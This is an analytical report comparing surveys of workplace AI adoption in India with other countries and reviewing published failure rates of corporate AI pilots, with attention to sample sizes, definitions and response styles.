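In June, Salesforce issued a separate release on the Saudi findings, which Mid-East.info reproduces in *Saudi Arabia's Desk Workers Show Strong Confidence in the Technology* (2026) and Ismail covered on 10 June in *Salesforce Study* (2026). Salesforce still listed Saudi Arabia among the countries in its Singapore release of 8 July, but later removed it from its American story and left it out of the India release of 30 July. The total of "over 1,500" respondents stayed the same, but it fits a survey with or without the Saudi sample, because 13 samples of 120 make 1,560 and 14 make 1,680.

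The published global figure of 37% for scepticism appears to include Saudi Arabia, but this is an inference. The average of the country figures is 36.6% with Saudi Arabia and 38.2% without it, so if all the samples were the same size, 37% fits only with Saudi Arabia included. Rounding alone could not bring the average without Saudi Arabia down to 37%. Even if Salesforce had rounded every country's figure up by half a point, the average of the other 13 countries would be 37.7%, which rounds to 38%. Unequal samples could bring it down, because the United States, the United Kingdom and France had the most sceptics. If their samples were about a fifth smaller than the others, the average without Saudi Arabia would also round to 37%.

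For India, this matters mainly because it could affect the country's first places on unsuccessful pilots and core use. Salesforce has not published Saudi figures for either measure, and neither of the original charts had a Saudi dot, although the code contained an unused setting for a Saudi label on the pilots chart. If the two global averages include Saudi Arabia, and the samples were equal, they limit what its figures could have been. A 14-country average that rounds to 28% would put Saudi Arabia between roughly 20% and 34% on unsuccessful pilots, below India's 38%. An average that rounds to 11% would put its core use between roughly 8% and 22%, so it could have been higher than India's 16%. That is less likely because Salesforce's Saudi release presented "daily, core use" as an opportunity still to be taken, which would be strange if Saudi Arabia had the highest core use in the study.

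## Does India lead the world in using AI at work?

Salesforce interviewed too few Indians to show that they lead on core use, but larger surveys of office workers also rank India at or near the top. Estimates for whole populations rank it around 64th. Both rankings can be right because most Indians do not work at a desk.

### Surveys of office workers

In June 2025, Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2025) reported that 92% of Indian respondents to its annual *AI at Work* survey used generative AI daily or several times a week. This was the highest share in 11 markets (ten countries and a group of four Gulf states). According to the Japanese edition of the slides (BCG, 2025), the Indian sample was 1,031 people and the average across all markets was 72%. The Gulf states came second at 87%, followed by Spain at 78%. The United States and France were at 64%, and Japan was last at 51%.

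BCG recruited leaders, managers and frontline employees in equal numbers, although companies have far more frontline employees than managers or leaders. Across the survey, 85% of leaders were regular users, compared with 78% of managers and only 51% of frontline employees. At those rates, in a workforce with 80% frontline employees, 15% managers and 5% leaders, 57% would be regular users overall, instead of the survey's 72%. India's 92% is probably too high for the same reason.

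India still leads when managers are excluded. In the next edition, BCG (2026) surveyed 11,749 people in 14 markets and published results by market for frontline employees alone, meaning office staff who manage nobody. In India, 95% of them were regular AI users, compared with 93% in the Gulf states, 86% in Australia, 62% in the United States, France and Italy, and an average of 74%. BCG had fewer than 300 frontline respondents per market on average, so chance could explain India's two-point lead over the Gulf states, but not its 33-point lead over the United States. All the respondents worked for companies with revenue of at least $100 million, so the results don't cover small firms.

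India's rank also depends on which countries a survey includes. In an Asia-Pacific edition, BCG (2025) combined the Indian and Japanese answers with new interviews in seven other countries. Indonesia came just behind India, with 89% to India's 92%, and China was at 87%. BCG had only 250 respondents in Indonesia, too few to show that the two countries differ. Salesforce surveyed neither Indonesia nor China.

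The accounting and consulting firm EY reported a lower figure for India in the same year. *India leads globally on 'AI Advantage' at work* (2025) states that around 62% of Indians regularly use generative AI at work, but does not define "regularly". The figure is based on 800 employees, all of whom worked for organisations with at least 1,000 staff, according to EY's global release (2025). EY described India as "among the highest AI adopters globally" and claimed first place only for a score called AI Advantage, on which India had 53 points and the average was 34.

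EY said in its Indian release that this score measures how much time employees save. But in a summary of the survey, EY (2026) described what appears to be the same score as a combination of six employee variables that predict use and productivity. Almost half the weight goes to skills, which EY describes in terms of the employee's learning and manager. A country could therefore score well because its workers reported good training and supportive managers, even if no more of them used AI than workers elsewhere. Indonesia was close behind India on this score too, with 50 points.

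Sharma (2026), in *Who is the 'Frontier Professional'?*, reported that 32% of Indian AI users qualify as "Frontier Professionals", twice the global 16% and the highest share among 10 markets. Microsoft uses this term for workers who report using AI agents for complex or multi-step work, routinely redesigning their workflows around AI, and taking part in structured AI practices that others can repeat. Of the figures for India, this share of AI users is the easiest to mistake for an adoption rate.

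Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 2,000 knowledge workers in each market, conducted between February and April 2026, which excluded anyone who never used generative AI for work. India's 32% is therefore a share of workers who use AI, not of all knowledge workers. A country where one office worker in ten uses AI could score higher than a country where nine in ten do, if the few users were enthusiasts. India also raises the average Microsoft compares it with, because it supplied about 640 of the 3,233 Frontier Professionals. The average for the other nine markets is about 14%.

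Microsoft later added 11 markets, according to *Filipino Workers Outpace Global Peers in AI-Driven Reinvention* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft (2026) found that 33% of surveyed workers in Indonesia and 32% in Thailand were Frontier Professionals. India is therefore first among the original ten markets but not among all those surveyed. The headline of Microsoft's Indian release is consistent with this, describing India as "among the world's leading Frontier workforces".

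### How one country can score 16%, 62% and 92%

An accountant at a large company in Pune might ask a chatbot to tidy her emails most mornings and occasionally to repair a spreadsheet formula, but still keep the accounts as she always has. BCG would count her as a regular user, and EY probably would too, depending on how she interpreted "regularly". If Salesforce asked whether AI was part of her core workflow, she might well say no, because she could do her job without it. Microsoft would include her in its survey but would not call her a Frontier Professional.

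| Survey | Who answered in India | What the figure measures | India | Average | India's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, 2025–26 | 120 desk workers | AI is part of core workflow | 16% | 11% | 1st of 13 |
| BCG, 2025 | 1,031 leaders, managers and frontline employees | Use several times a week or daily | 92% | 72% | 1st of 11 |
| BCG, 2026 | Frontline employees | Use several times a week or daily | 95% | 74% | 1st of 14 |
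| EY, 2025 | 800 employees of large organisations | Regular use at work | 62% | – | "Among the highest" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 2,000 AI users | Three kinds of advanced use | 32% | 16% | 1st of the original 10 |

The difference in questions explains most of the gap between 16% and 92%, since far more people use AI several times a week than build their work around it. It explains less of the gap between 62% and 92%, because "regularly" and "several times a week" could describe the same habit. The large share of leaders and managers in BCG's sample probably accounts for some of that gap. The answer options may also have raised BCG's figure. The Asia-Pacific edition shows four levels of use: several times a week or daily, two to three times a month, rarely, and never. Someone who used AI once a week had to choose between the first two, and counted as a regular user if they chose the first.

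Comparing percentages from different questions can even reverse India's position. In another release about the same survey, EY (2025) reported that 88% of employees worldwide use AI at work, mostly for basic tasks such as searching for information. That figure includes people who use AI only now and then, so comparing it with India's 62% would make India look well below average.

India ranks first for core use in Salesforce's survey and for frequent use in BCG's, but the two measures otherwise rank countries differently. Across the eight countries in both Salesforce's survey and BCG's 2025 survey, the correlation between the results is about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that the two figures rise together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. Without India it is about −0.1. Japan was last in BCG's survey but third in Salesforce's, and Italy was second in Salesforce's survey but shared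 last place among frontline employees in BCG's 2026 edition. Part of the disagreement is chance, because Salesforce's samples were small. BCG's results support the claim that Indian office workers use AI often, but they don't support Salesforce's ranking of countries by core use.

### AI use in the whole population

Every survey so far leaves out people without office jobs. Microsoft also estimates the share of all people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product at work, at home or for study. In the second half of 2025, the share was 15.7% in India, 16.3% worldwide and 64% in the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first. *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption* and BOOM's *India Stands 63rd Among 147 Countries In AI Adoption* differ by one place on India's rank.

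Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the worldwide share of working-age people using AI rose to 17.8%. India was still outside the top 25 economies, the last of which was Italy at 30.2%. Microsoft's second-quarter figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), were 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, broadly the developing countries. The gap between the two groups was still widening.

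These estimates are based on product usage data rather than self-reports. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for differences in device access, mobile use, internet access and the market shares of operating systems. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) describes the result as usage on Microsoft platforms "scaled up" to the working-age population.

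The scaling is especially weak for India, where there are about 730 million smartphones and many people go online without ever using a Windows computer. If they use AI on their phones more than Microsoft assumes, the 15.7% is too low. But the true figure would have to be almost twice as high to match the 28.3% in the United States, and about four times as high to match the Emirates.

India could also be ranked by its number of AI users. Roughly two thirds of its 1.45 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so a usage rate of 15.7% means around 150 million users. The same calculation gives about 60 million for the United States, so India has more than twice as many users, though its rate of use is a little over half as high. India may not be first even by this count, because China's working-age population is about as large. The number of users matters to companies looking for customers, which helps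 explain why AI companies talk about India as a leading market, but it doesn't show how likely an Indian worker is to use AI.

### How many Indians have desk jobs?

Desk workers probably make up well below 30% of India's workforce, though the official categories do not match Salesforce's definition of a desk worker and so cannot give an exact share. India's official Periodic Labour Force Survey for 2023–24 found about 46% of workers in agriculture, 12% in construction and 11% in manufacturing. Services employed most of the remaining 30% or so, but they include shops, hotels, restaurants and transport, where most people do not work at a desk. Some factory and construction employees do office work, which raises the share of desk workers slightly.

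A rough calculation shows how BCG's 92% and Microsoft's 15.7% could both be true. If 60% of Indians aged 15 to 64 have a job and a fifth of those jobs are desk jobs, desk workers would be 12% of the working-age population. If 92% of them used AI, they would account for about 11 of Microsoft's 15.7 percentage points, leaving fewer than five for everyone else, including students. This calculation extends BCG's result, which applies only to larger companies, to all desk workers.

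Differences in the share of desk jobs can also reverse a ranking. If a fifth of Indian workers have desk jobs, Salesforce's 16% amounts to about 3% of all workers. Salesforce found core use among 10% of Dutch desk workers, which would be 5% of all workers if half of Dutch workers had desk jobs. India would then be ahead of the Netherlands among desk workers but behind it among all workers. Readers can't tell from the headline "India Leads in Workplace AI Adoption" whether it compares desk workers or all workers.

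Measured figures from Thailand also show that a country can have relatively few AI users but a high proportion of advanced ones among them. In Microsoft's worker survey, 32% of Thai AI users were Frontier Professionals, the same share as in India. But only 13.4% of working-age Thais used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026).

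Salesforce's respondents tend to report less core use of AI in countries where Microsoft estimates that more of the population uses it. The correlation is about −0.6 across 11 of Salesforce's countries (all but Japan and Mexico). In Singapore, Microsoft estimates that 61% of working-age people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, but only 6% of Salesforce's respondents reported core use. In Italy the figures were 28% and 15%.

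Salesforce surveyed only people familiar with AI, which may contribute to the negative correlation because it probably raises the figures most where AI is still unusual. People may also stop thinking of AI as a core part of their work once everybody has it, just as few office workers would mention their web browser. With 11 countries and such small samples, both explanations are only possibilities. But the correlation makes it hard to treat core use as a measure of how far AI has spread in a country.

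### Adoption by Indian firms

Surveys of firms don't measure how many workers use AI, because a company can adopt AI that few of its employees use, and employees can use AI that their company never bought. The Aon study mentioned earlier found that 43% of organisations in India had deployed AI. EY's *India's AI shift from pilots to performance* (2025), based on a study with the Confederation of Indian Industry, reports that 47% had multiple AI uses "live in production". That is a stricter test than having deployed AI once, so the two results are less similar than the percentages suggest. Both studies cover only India, so they can't show how it ranks against other countries.

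International comparisons of firms mostly rely on what their employees say. In 2025, BCG asked respondents whether their company had integrated AI agents into its workflows. Brazil came first at 18%, followed by India at 17%, Spain at 16% and the United States at 15%, with an average of 13%. The gap between India and the United States was two points, compared with 28 points for personal use. India was further above average in Microsoft's 2026 survey. Sharma reports that 34% of Indian organisations have agent workflows at the level of a whole business function, compared with 26% globally. But Microsoft's figures come only from AI users, and several may have described the same employer.

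The evidence that Indian companies lead is therefore much thinner than the evidence that Indian office workers use AI often.

### Do Indians answer surveys differently?

People in different countries may answer survey questions differently even when their experience is the same. Survey researchers call these habits of answering response styles. One is acquiescence, a tendency to agree or say yes whatever the question. Another is a preference for the positive end of a scale, so that one person gives an experience six out of ten and another gives the same experience eight. If either habit is more common in India, it could raise India's position in surveys even if workers there use AI no differently from workers elsewhere.

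EY's results give some reason to suspect this. Besides its AI score, EY calculated a "Talent Health" score from employees' views on their employer's culture, pay and opportunities to develop. India came first on this too, with 82 points against an average of 65. Italy and Finland tied for the lowest Talent Health score, at 43, and were also at or near the bottom on AI, with 16 and 12 points. Indian employees may really be happier at work, and good employers may also provide better AI training. But the same pattern would appear if employees tended to choose high ratings in India and low ones in Finland.

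BCG's 2026 results are similar. NewKerala's *70% of Indian AI Users Save a Full Workday Weekly* (2026) reports that 70% of India's frontline AI users said they saved at least a full workday every week, compared with 42% across all markets. India also had the highest shares reporting greater job satisfaction (88%) and changed expectations about skills (96%). Heavier use of AI could explain these results, but so could a tendency to give positive answers.

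Response style has a larger effect when a classification requires several positive answers. Microsoft counts someone as a Frontier Professional only if they report all three kinds of behaviour. If the three answers were independent and equally common, a global share of 16% would require 54% of respondents to report each one, since 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54 is about 0.16. India's 32% would require 68%. A difference of 14 points on each question would therefore double the final figure. But people who report one behaviour are more likely to report the others, so the difference would have to be larger.

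Indian respondents were also well above the global figure on other questions in Microsoft's survey, including some that did not measure AI use. For example, 63% said that checking the quality of AI output was becoming more important, compared with 50% globally, and 44% said their leaders were aligned on AI, compared with 26%. But almost the same share in India (87%) as globally (86%) said they treated AI output as a starting point and remained responsible for the thinking. This does not rule out a general tendency among Indian respondents to agree with survey statements, because such a tendency would make little difference on a question where almost everyone agrees.

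A better check is a question that doesn't let respondents agree with everything. In its Asia-Pacific edition, BCG reported people's two main feelings about AI's effect on their work. Optimism was one of the two for 59% of Indians, about the same as the regional average of 60% and well below China's 70%. But 54% of Indians chose confidence, compared with 35% across the region, and every other country was far lower. Indians stood out even though they could not choose every feeling, so a tendency to agree is unlikely to explain all their high scores.

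Response style matters most for agree-or-disagree questions, ratings and vague terms such as "regularly" or "core workflow". It should matter less when people choose between stated frequencies, although they can still exaggerate by choosing "several times a week". India's 16% for core use is therefore more open to distortion from response style than its 92% for frequent use, and it is also less precise. Microsoft's population estimates avoid the problem because they do not depend on people's answers.

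Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, would also raise the 38%. A preference for positive answers would lower it, because people who have it should be less likely to call a pilot a failure. India's high figures for both core use and unsuccessful pilots fit acquiescence better than positivity. Italy fits neither very well, since its workers were second most likely to report core use and least likely to report an unsuccessful pilot. Without the questionnaire, nobody can say how much of India's result comes from the way people answered.

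### The lead that survives

Office workers at larger Indian companies are more likely to report using AI several times a week than their counterparts in the United States, Japan and the large European economies. BCG found large gaps in two consecutive years using a fairly concrete question, and the second year's result holds among staff who don't manage anyone. National differences in how people answer surveys might explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain 33 points. The Gulf states and Indonesia are too close to India for its first place to be secure.

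The claim does not extend to Indian workers in general, and even less to the population as a whole, which uses AI slightly less than the world average. There is also no good evidence that Indian firms are ahead of firms everywhere else.

In BCG's 2025 survey, Indian respondents were 28% more likely than average to use AI regularly, but that lead is of limited use in explaining why 38% of Indian workers reported an unsuccessful pilot. Indian workers would need 36% more exposure to pilots to account for their higher rate of reported failures, and personal use of AI is a poor guide to that exposure.

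## How often do AI pilots fail by other measures?

Published failure rates for AI projects range from about a third to 95%. Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Some researchers counted organisations and others counted projects, and "failure" has meant anything from cancellation to a lack of measurable profit.

### The 95% from MIT NANDA

The best-known figure comes from NANDA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and develops ways for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed over 300 AI projects that companies had made public. NANDA released the results that August in *The GenAI Divide*.

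*The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025* separates general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT from tools built or bought for a particular task. Of the organisations studied, 80% had investigated general-purpose tools, 50% had piloted them and 40% had successfully implemented them. For task-specific tools, the shares were 60%, 20% and 5%. One lawyer said that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but that she still used ChatGPT for drafting because its output was better.

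The 95% covers every organisation outside that last 5%, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool, some of which may have been using ChatGPT successfully. Among the organisations that did pilot one, 25% succeeded (5 out of 20). The equivalent success rate for general-purpose tools is 80% (the published figure is about 83%, perhaps calculated from unrounded numbers).

The 25% is a share of organisations, not pilots, and some organisations may have run several pilots. The success rate among pilots could be well below 25%, or above it if the successful organisations ran most of the pilots and most of those worked.

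"The GenAI Divide" uses its 5% figure in several different claims. It says that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return", that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value, and that 5% of custom tools reached production, meaning regular use. Its chart does not quite support any of these claims. The paper also defines success in two ways. Under the chart, a tool is successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. A tool that saved each user ten minutes a day might meet the second definition but not the first.

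The 5% is hard to reconcile with another reported result, that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built internally. If those are success rates, the overall rate must be between 33% and 67%, which is above 25% and far above 5%. A looser definition of success could explain the difference, but the table labels these figures as shares of deployments, in which case they would not be success rates.

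The interviewers asked how many generative AI pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many it had since deployed at scale. The authors did not publish the totals, which would have given a failure rate for pilots.

### How journalists and critics read it

*MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), published in Fortune on 18 August 2025, reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Other outlets repeated the claim, and Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks it contributed to a fall in American technology shares. Wiblin also noticed that Fortune had described the evidence as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the real numbers. MIT later described the work as unpublished and not peer-reviewed.

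Wiblin objects mainly to the arithmetic of the 5% and the 20%. He adds that the bar for success was very high, since a project that broke even, or was on course to make money the following year, would count as a failure. The tools also ran on AI models from 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who makes a similar point about the bar for success. Werbach says that "unsuccessful" in the chart "explicitly does not mean 'zero returns'". Raynovich's own counter-evidence, a database of over 130 companies that reported gains from AI, is weaker because, as he acknowledges, he collected successes.

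The sample was also small. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, 5% is two or three organisations. With three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. About ten organisations would have piloted a task-specific tool, and if three of them succeeded, the interval for their success rate would be 7% to 65%. Both intervals assume a random sample, but the interviews covered only organisations that were willing to take part.

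The critics also point to the authors' interests. The authors concluded that companies need AI agents that learn and remember, and named NANDA among the technologies that would provide them. Even so, they seem to have found in their interviews that by mid-2025 few organisations had a task-specific tool with a clear and lasting benefit, while general-purpose tools were widespread. Bordoloi thought the more important finding was how much employees were doing with AI on their own initiative. Workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed reported regularly using personal AI tools for work, although only 40% of companies had bought a subscription.

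Looser definitions of success give much better results. dwealth.news' *Show Me the Money* contrasts the NANDA figure with a Wharton survey of roughly 800 business leaders, who reported positive returns. That survey counted benefits such as individual productivity and staff retention as well as profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But in McKinsey's November 2025 survey of 1,993 people, only 39% attributed any effect on their organisation's earnings to AI, according to IntuitionLabs.

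### Projects that companies dropped

Surveys can avoid the problem of measuring profit by asking companies whether they abandoned projects. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The average company scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which are small trials to test whether an idea works.

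Both figures appear to come from one question, in which respondents whose organisations had AI in production or in trials estimated the percentage of their proofs of concept they abandoned before production. The 46% is the average answer, and the 42% is presumably the share of respondents who gave an answer above half. An average across companies can differ a lot from the share of projects that fail, because a company with two projects counts as much as one with 20. If the first drops both projects and the second drops two, the average of their rates is 55%, but only four of the 22 projects, or 18%, were dropped.

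People often cite the 42% as a 2025 figure, but the 1,006 respondents answered in October and November 2024. CIO Dive (2025) reported that they were in North America and Europe, so the survey does not cover India.

S&P Global's more recent *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reported in June that companies considered 46% of the AI initiatives they had launched in the past year to be on track for a positive return within 12 months. The earlier 46% figure was the share of trials that companies scrapped. Companies assessed 37% of the initiatives as live and delivering value. Some of the other 63% had not failed but were only months old and still being built. S&P Global's *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) summarises the same research programme as finding that companies see most projects as delivering value but have many stuck in limited deployment.

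The usual figure for AI agents is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Sneider (2026) repeats the prediction in a review of AI failures, but the deadline is more than a year away, so the figure should not be counted as a measured failure rate. Gartner had earlier predicted that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. S&P Global's 46% was already higher than that in late 2024, but it covers all kinds of AI and is an average across companies, so it does not show whether Gartner was right.

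A survey of Russian companies shows how much the failure rate of AI pilots depends on what counts as failure. www1.ru (2026) reported that 50 large organisations had brought only 7–10% of their 2025 generative AI pilots into full use, and its headline said that Russian business had ended nine projects out of ten. But the rest included pilots that were still running or had changed direction. Experts put the share that companies had ended at about 30–40%.

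### Projects that fell short of expectations

The most recent large survey is by Genpact, a consulting and outsourcing company. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026), published in Newsweek in November, reports that Genpact surveyed 2,005 executives in 17 industries. On a weighted average, 49% of the AI initiatives their organisations had funded in the previous 24 months had delivered the expected business value.

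This standard differs from profit because it depends on what each company expected. A retailer hoping to save an hour a week may be satisfied with a tool that would disappoint one hoping to halve its support team. Only 15% of the executives said their organisations had fully connected AI investments to specific lines of profit and loss, so many of the others must have judged value on looser evidence. Genpact sells services for reorganising companies around AI agents and sponsored a Newsweek webinar advertised at the top of the article. The consultancy Teneo got a similar result in late 2025 from more than 350 executives at large firms. TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026* reports that fewer than half of their current AI projects had delivered a return on investment.

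Orgvue's *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026) comes closest to Salesforce's measure. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed 1,163 senior decision-makers in eight countries and territories, not including India. It reported that 35% of organisations had AI projects that failed and another 43% had projects stuck in the pilot stage. Orgvue added these to get its headline figure of 78%, which suggests it counted each organisation in only one group. If so, the 35% could leave out some organisations that had both a failed project and a stuck one.

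### Figures for India

Indian surveys mostly measure how far companies have got with AI. EY's *The AIdea of India*, which surveyed over 200 business leaders in 2025, reports that 47% of organisations have several AI uses in production and 23% are at an early stage or running pilots. A company with several uses in production may still have dropped many pilots, and one in the 23% may have only just started its first, so EY's figures cannot confirm or contradict the 38%.

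De Lima and colleagues, however, report that in a survey from late 2025, 20% of Indian firms planned to invest in AI in the following year, compared with 28% globally. That survey covers a much broader range of businesses than EY's, including manufacturers. The lower figure for India is a reason to be cautious about assuming that Indian organisations run more pilots than others, although the survey measured plans to invest, not the number of pilots.

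The table puts the main figures together, including Salesforce's. Some count failures and others successes.

| Source | Unit counted | Informant | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, 2025 | Organisations | People at 52 organisations | Task-specific tool with a marked, sustained benefit | 5% of all; 25% of those that piloted one |
| S&P Global, late 2024 | Companies | 1,006 respondents in North America and Europe | Abandoned most AI projects before production | 42% |
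| S&P Global, late 2024 | Proofs of concept, averaged by company | Same respondents | Abandoned before production | 46% |
| De Lima and colleagues, 2026 | AI initiatives from the past year | Organisations investing in AI | Live and delivering value | 37% |
| Genpact, 2026 | AI initiatives funded in 24 months | 2,005 executives | Delivered the expected value | 49% |
| Gartner, 2025 | AI agent projects | Gartner's analysts | Cancelled by the end of 2027 | Over 40% (forecast) |
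| Orgvue, 2026 | Organisations | 1,163 senior decision-makers | Had AI projects fail | 35% |
| www1.ru, 2026 | Generative AI pilots | 50 large Russian organisations | Not in full use | About 90% |
| EY, 2025 | Organisations in India | Over 200 business leaders | At an early stage or running pilots | 23% |
| Salesforce, 2025–26 | Desk workers | 120 in India; over 1,500 in all | Reported an unsuccessful pilot | 38% in India; 28% globally |

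### Ten pilots at one company

Suppose the furniture retailer tries ten AI tools in a year. Two trials never finish because the manager running them leaves. Three finish, but the retailer rejects the tools, including the one that drafts replies to customers. It adopts three more, for meeting notes, translation and stock forecasts, but measures no gain from them. The last two, which retouch catalogue photographs and check suppliers' invoices, clearly save money.

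| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all pilots did the retailer finish and turn down? | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| What share of finished pilots did it turn down? | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| What share of pilots never led to regular use? | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| What share of adopted tools brought no measured gain? | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| What share of all pilots brought no measured gain? | 8 of 10 | 80% |

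The 38% in this table has nothing to do with Salesforce's 38%.

The retailer's head of technology might answer S&P Global's question with 30% or 50%, depending on whether the two unfinished trials count as abandoned. Neither is more than half, so the retailer would not be among the companies that abandoned most of their projects. Under Genpact's definition, the share of successes could be from 20% to 50%, depending on what the retailer had expected from the three tools with no measured gain.

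The same year at one retailer can be reported as an 80% failure rate or as a rare AI success. In NANDA's chart, eight of the retailer's ten pilots would fall short, but the company would be among the successful 5% because at least one task-specific tool had a clear benefit. Orgvue could count the same company among those with failed projects.

### What rate would be normal?

The claim that 95% of enterprise AI projects fail sounds alarming partly because readers have nothing to compare it with. A fair comparison requires knowing how often companies' other projects fail. Goedecke (2025), in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, observed that the figure excites people who are already pessimistic about AI.

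The American research institute RAND is often cited for the failure rate of AI projects, though its research did not measure failure rates. Sneider cites its figure that over 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for information technology (IT) projects without AI, which would put ordinary IT projects at about 40%. RAND introduced the 80% figure in 2024 with the words "by some estimates". Its own research consisted of interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail.

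The failure rate for ordinary IT projects also depends on the definition of failure. The Standish Group, a consultancy that has tracked software projects since the 1990s, classed 29% of projects as successful in its CHAOS report for 2015, 52% as "challenged" (finished late, over budget or with an unsatisfactory result) and 19% as failed (cancelled or unused). Counting challenged projects as failures raises the failure rate from 19% to 71%. Researchers have criticised Standish's definitions and its refusal to share its data.

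Business experiments are in some ways a better comparison, because companies run them without knowing whether an idea will work. Online companies often test a change to a website by showing it to a random group of visitors. Even at Microsoft and Google, which know their websites extremely well, most of the ideas tested this way don't work. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke reported that about a third of such tests at Microsoft had good results, a third made no difference and a third made things worse. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10% to 20% had positive results.

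An AI pilot costs more than a test of a web page but commits the company to less than a new payroll system does. If about half of all pilots led nowhere, as S&P Global's respondents estimated, that would be unremarkable by the standards of either. A 95% failure rate would be bad by both standards, but NANDA did not find that 95% of pilots fail.

### Has a pilot failed if the company decides to stop?

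A pilot is meant to inform a decision, so it can be useful even when the answer is "no". *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide"*, a blog post by someone at the software vendor Paid, objects that NANDA's approach would count a programmer's two-week test of a database as a failure if it ended there, even though the test had answered the programmer's question.

Some invented figures show what such an answer can be worth. Suppose a trial costs the retailer $10,000 and adopting the tool everywhere costs $100,000. If the tool works, it saves $180,000, and if it does not, it saves nothing. The chance that it works is 40%. Adopting it without a trial would on average lose money:

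0.4 × $180,000 − $100,000 = −$28,000

With a trial that reliably shows whether the tool works, the retailer pays for full adoption only when it does:

0.4 × ($180,000 − $100,000) − $10,000 = $22,000

The retailer gains money on average, even though 60% of such trials end with a decision to stop. At these prices, a trial would be worth its cost even if only one tool in seven worked. This holds only if trials correctly show whether a tool works. A retailer may reject a good tool because it was tested without access to the retailer's delivery records.

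Some evidence suggests that successful companies stop projects readily. In a 2026 Gartner survey of 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million, described by TechInformed, high performers regularly stopped underperforming AI projects or moved the funding elsewhere. They reported positive returns from 81% of their initiatives. Low performers did not know the rate of return for 29% of theirs. Stopping weak projects could have raised the 81% by removing them from the count, so the survey does not prove that stopping projects causes better results.

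Sneider cites an estimate by the consultancy Pertama Partners that companies that abandon AI projects do so after a median of 11 months and $4.2 million in spending. Learning after three months that a tool does not suit a company is worth something, but a company that takes a year to find out may have spent more than the answer was worth.

On this view, the retailer's clearest failures are the two trials that ended without a decision. The three tools it adopted without any measured gain may also be worse outcomes than the three it rejected, because it will keep paying for the tools it adopted. The support staff who rewrote drafts for three months would probably still call their pilot unsuccessful in a poll.

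### Why the 38% and 28% do not fit on the same scale

India's 38% is a little below S&P Global's 42%, and the global 28% is below every measured failure figure in the table. India's lower figure doesn't show that AI pilots go better there than in North America and Europe, because S&P Global counted a company only if it had abandoned most of its projects, while Salesforce required only one unsuccessful pilot. S&P Global also restricted its question to organisations with AI in production or in trials, while Salesforce's percentages include workers whose employers may never have run a pilot.

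Salesforce's figure doesn't necessarily rise with the number of failed pilots. If a retailer has 200 desk workers and 76 of them know about a failed pilot, 38% could report one, whether the retailer had three failed pilots or six.

The Orgvue survey is roughly comparable to Salesforce's because both measure the share of respondents who report a failure. Five countries appear in both surveys: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore. In those countries, an average of 26% of Salesforce's respondents reported an unsuccessful pilot, compared with 35% of Orgvue's decision-makers across all its markets. The gap could arise because senior managers hear about more failures than their staff do. Orgvue also surveyed only medium and large organisations, which probably run more projects, and asked about AI projects in general. There is no equivalent figure from Indian decision-makers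 to compare with the 38%.

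## Why do workers say pilots failed, and does other evidence agree?

Indian workers most often blamed failed pilots on a lack of business context, but workers across the whole survey cited generic outputs and low trust more often. The table combines Salesforce's published percentages for India with those in its Singapore release. A dash means that no figure is public.

| Reason | India | Singapore | Global |
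|---|---|---|---|
| Results lacked business context | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Could not personalise the AI enough for a role or task | 31% | – | – |
| Generic outputs | 31% | 40% | 30% |
| Insufficient training | 29% | – | – |
| Too many different tools | 28% | – | – |
| Low trust in outputs | – | 38% | 28% |

In the United States, Salesforce ranked generic outputs first among workers' reasons for failed pilots, followed by insufficient training and low trust in outputs. Only about 46 to 58 Indian workers gave reasons, so much of the order in India's ranking could be due to chance.

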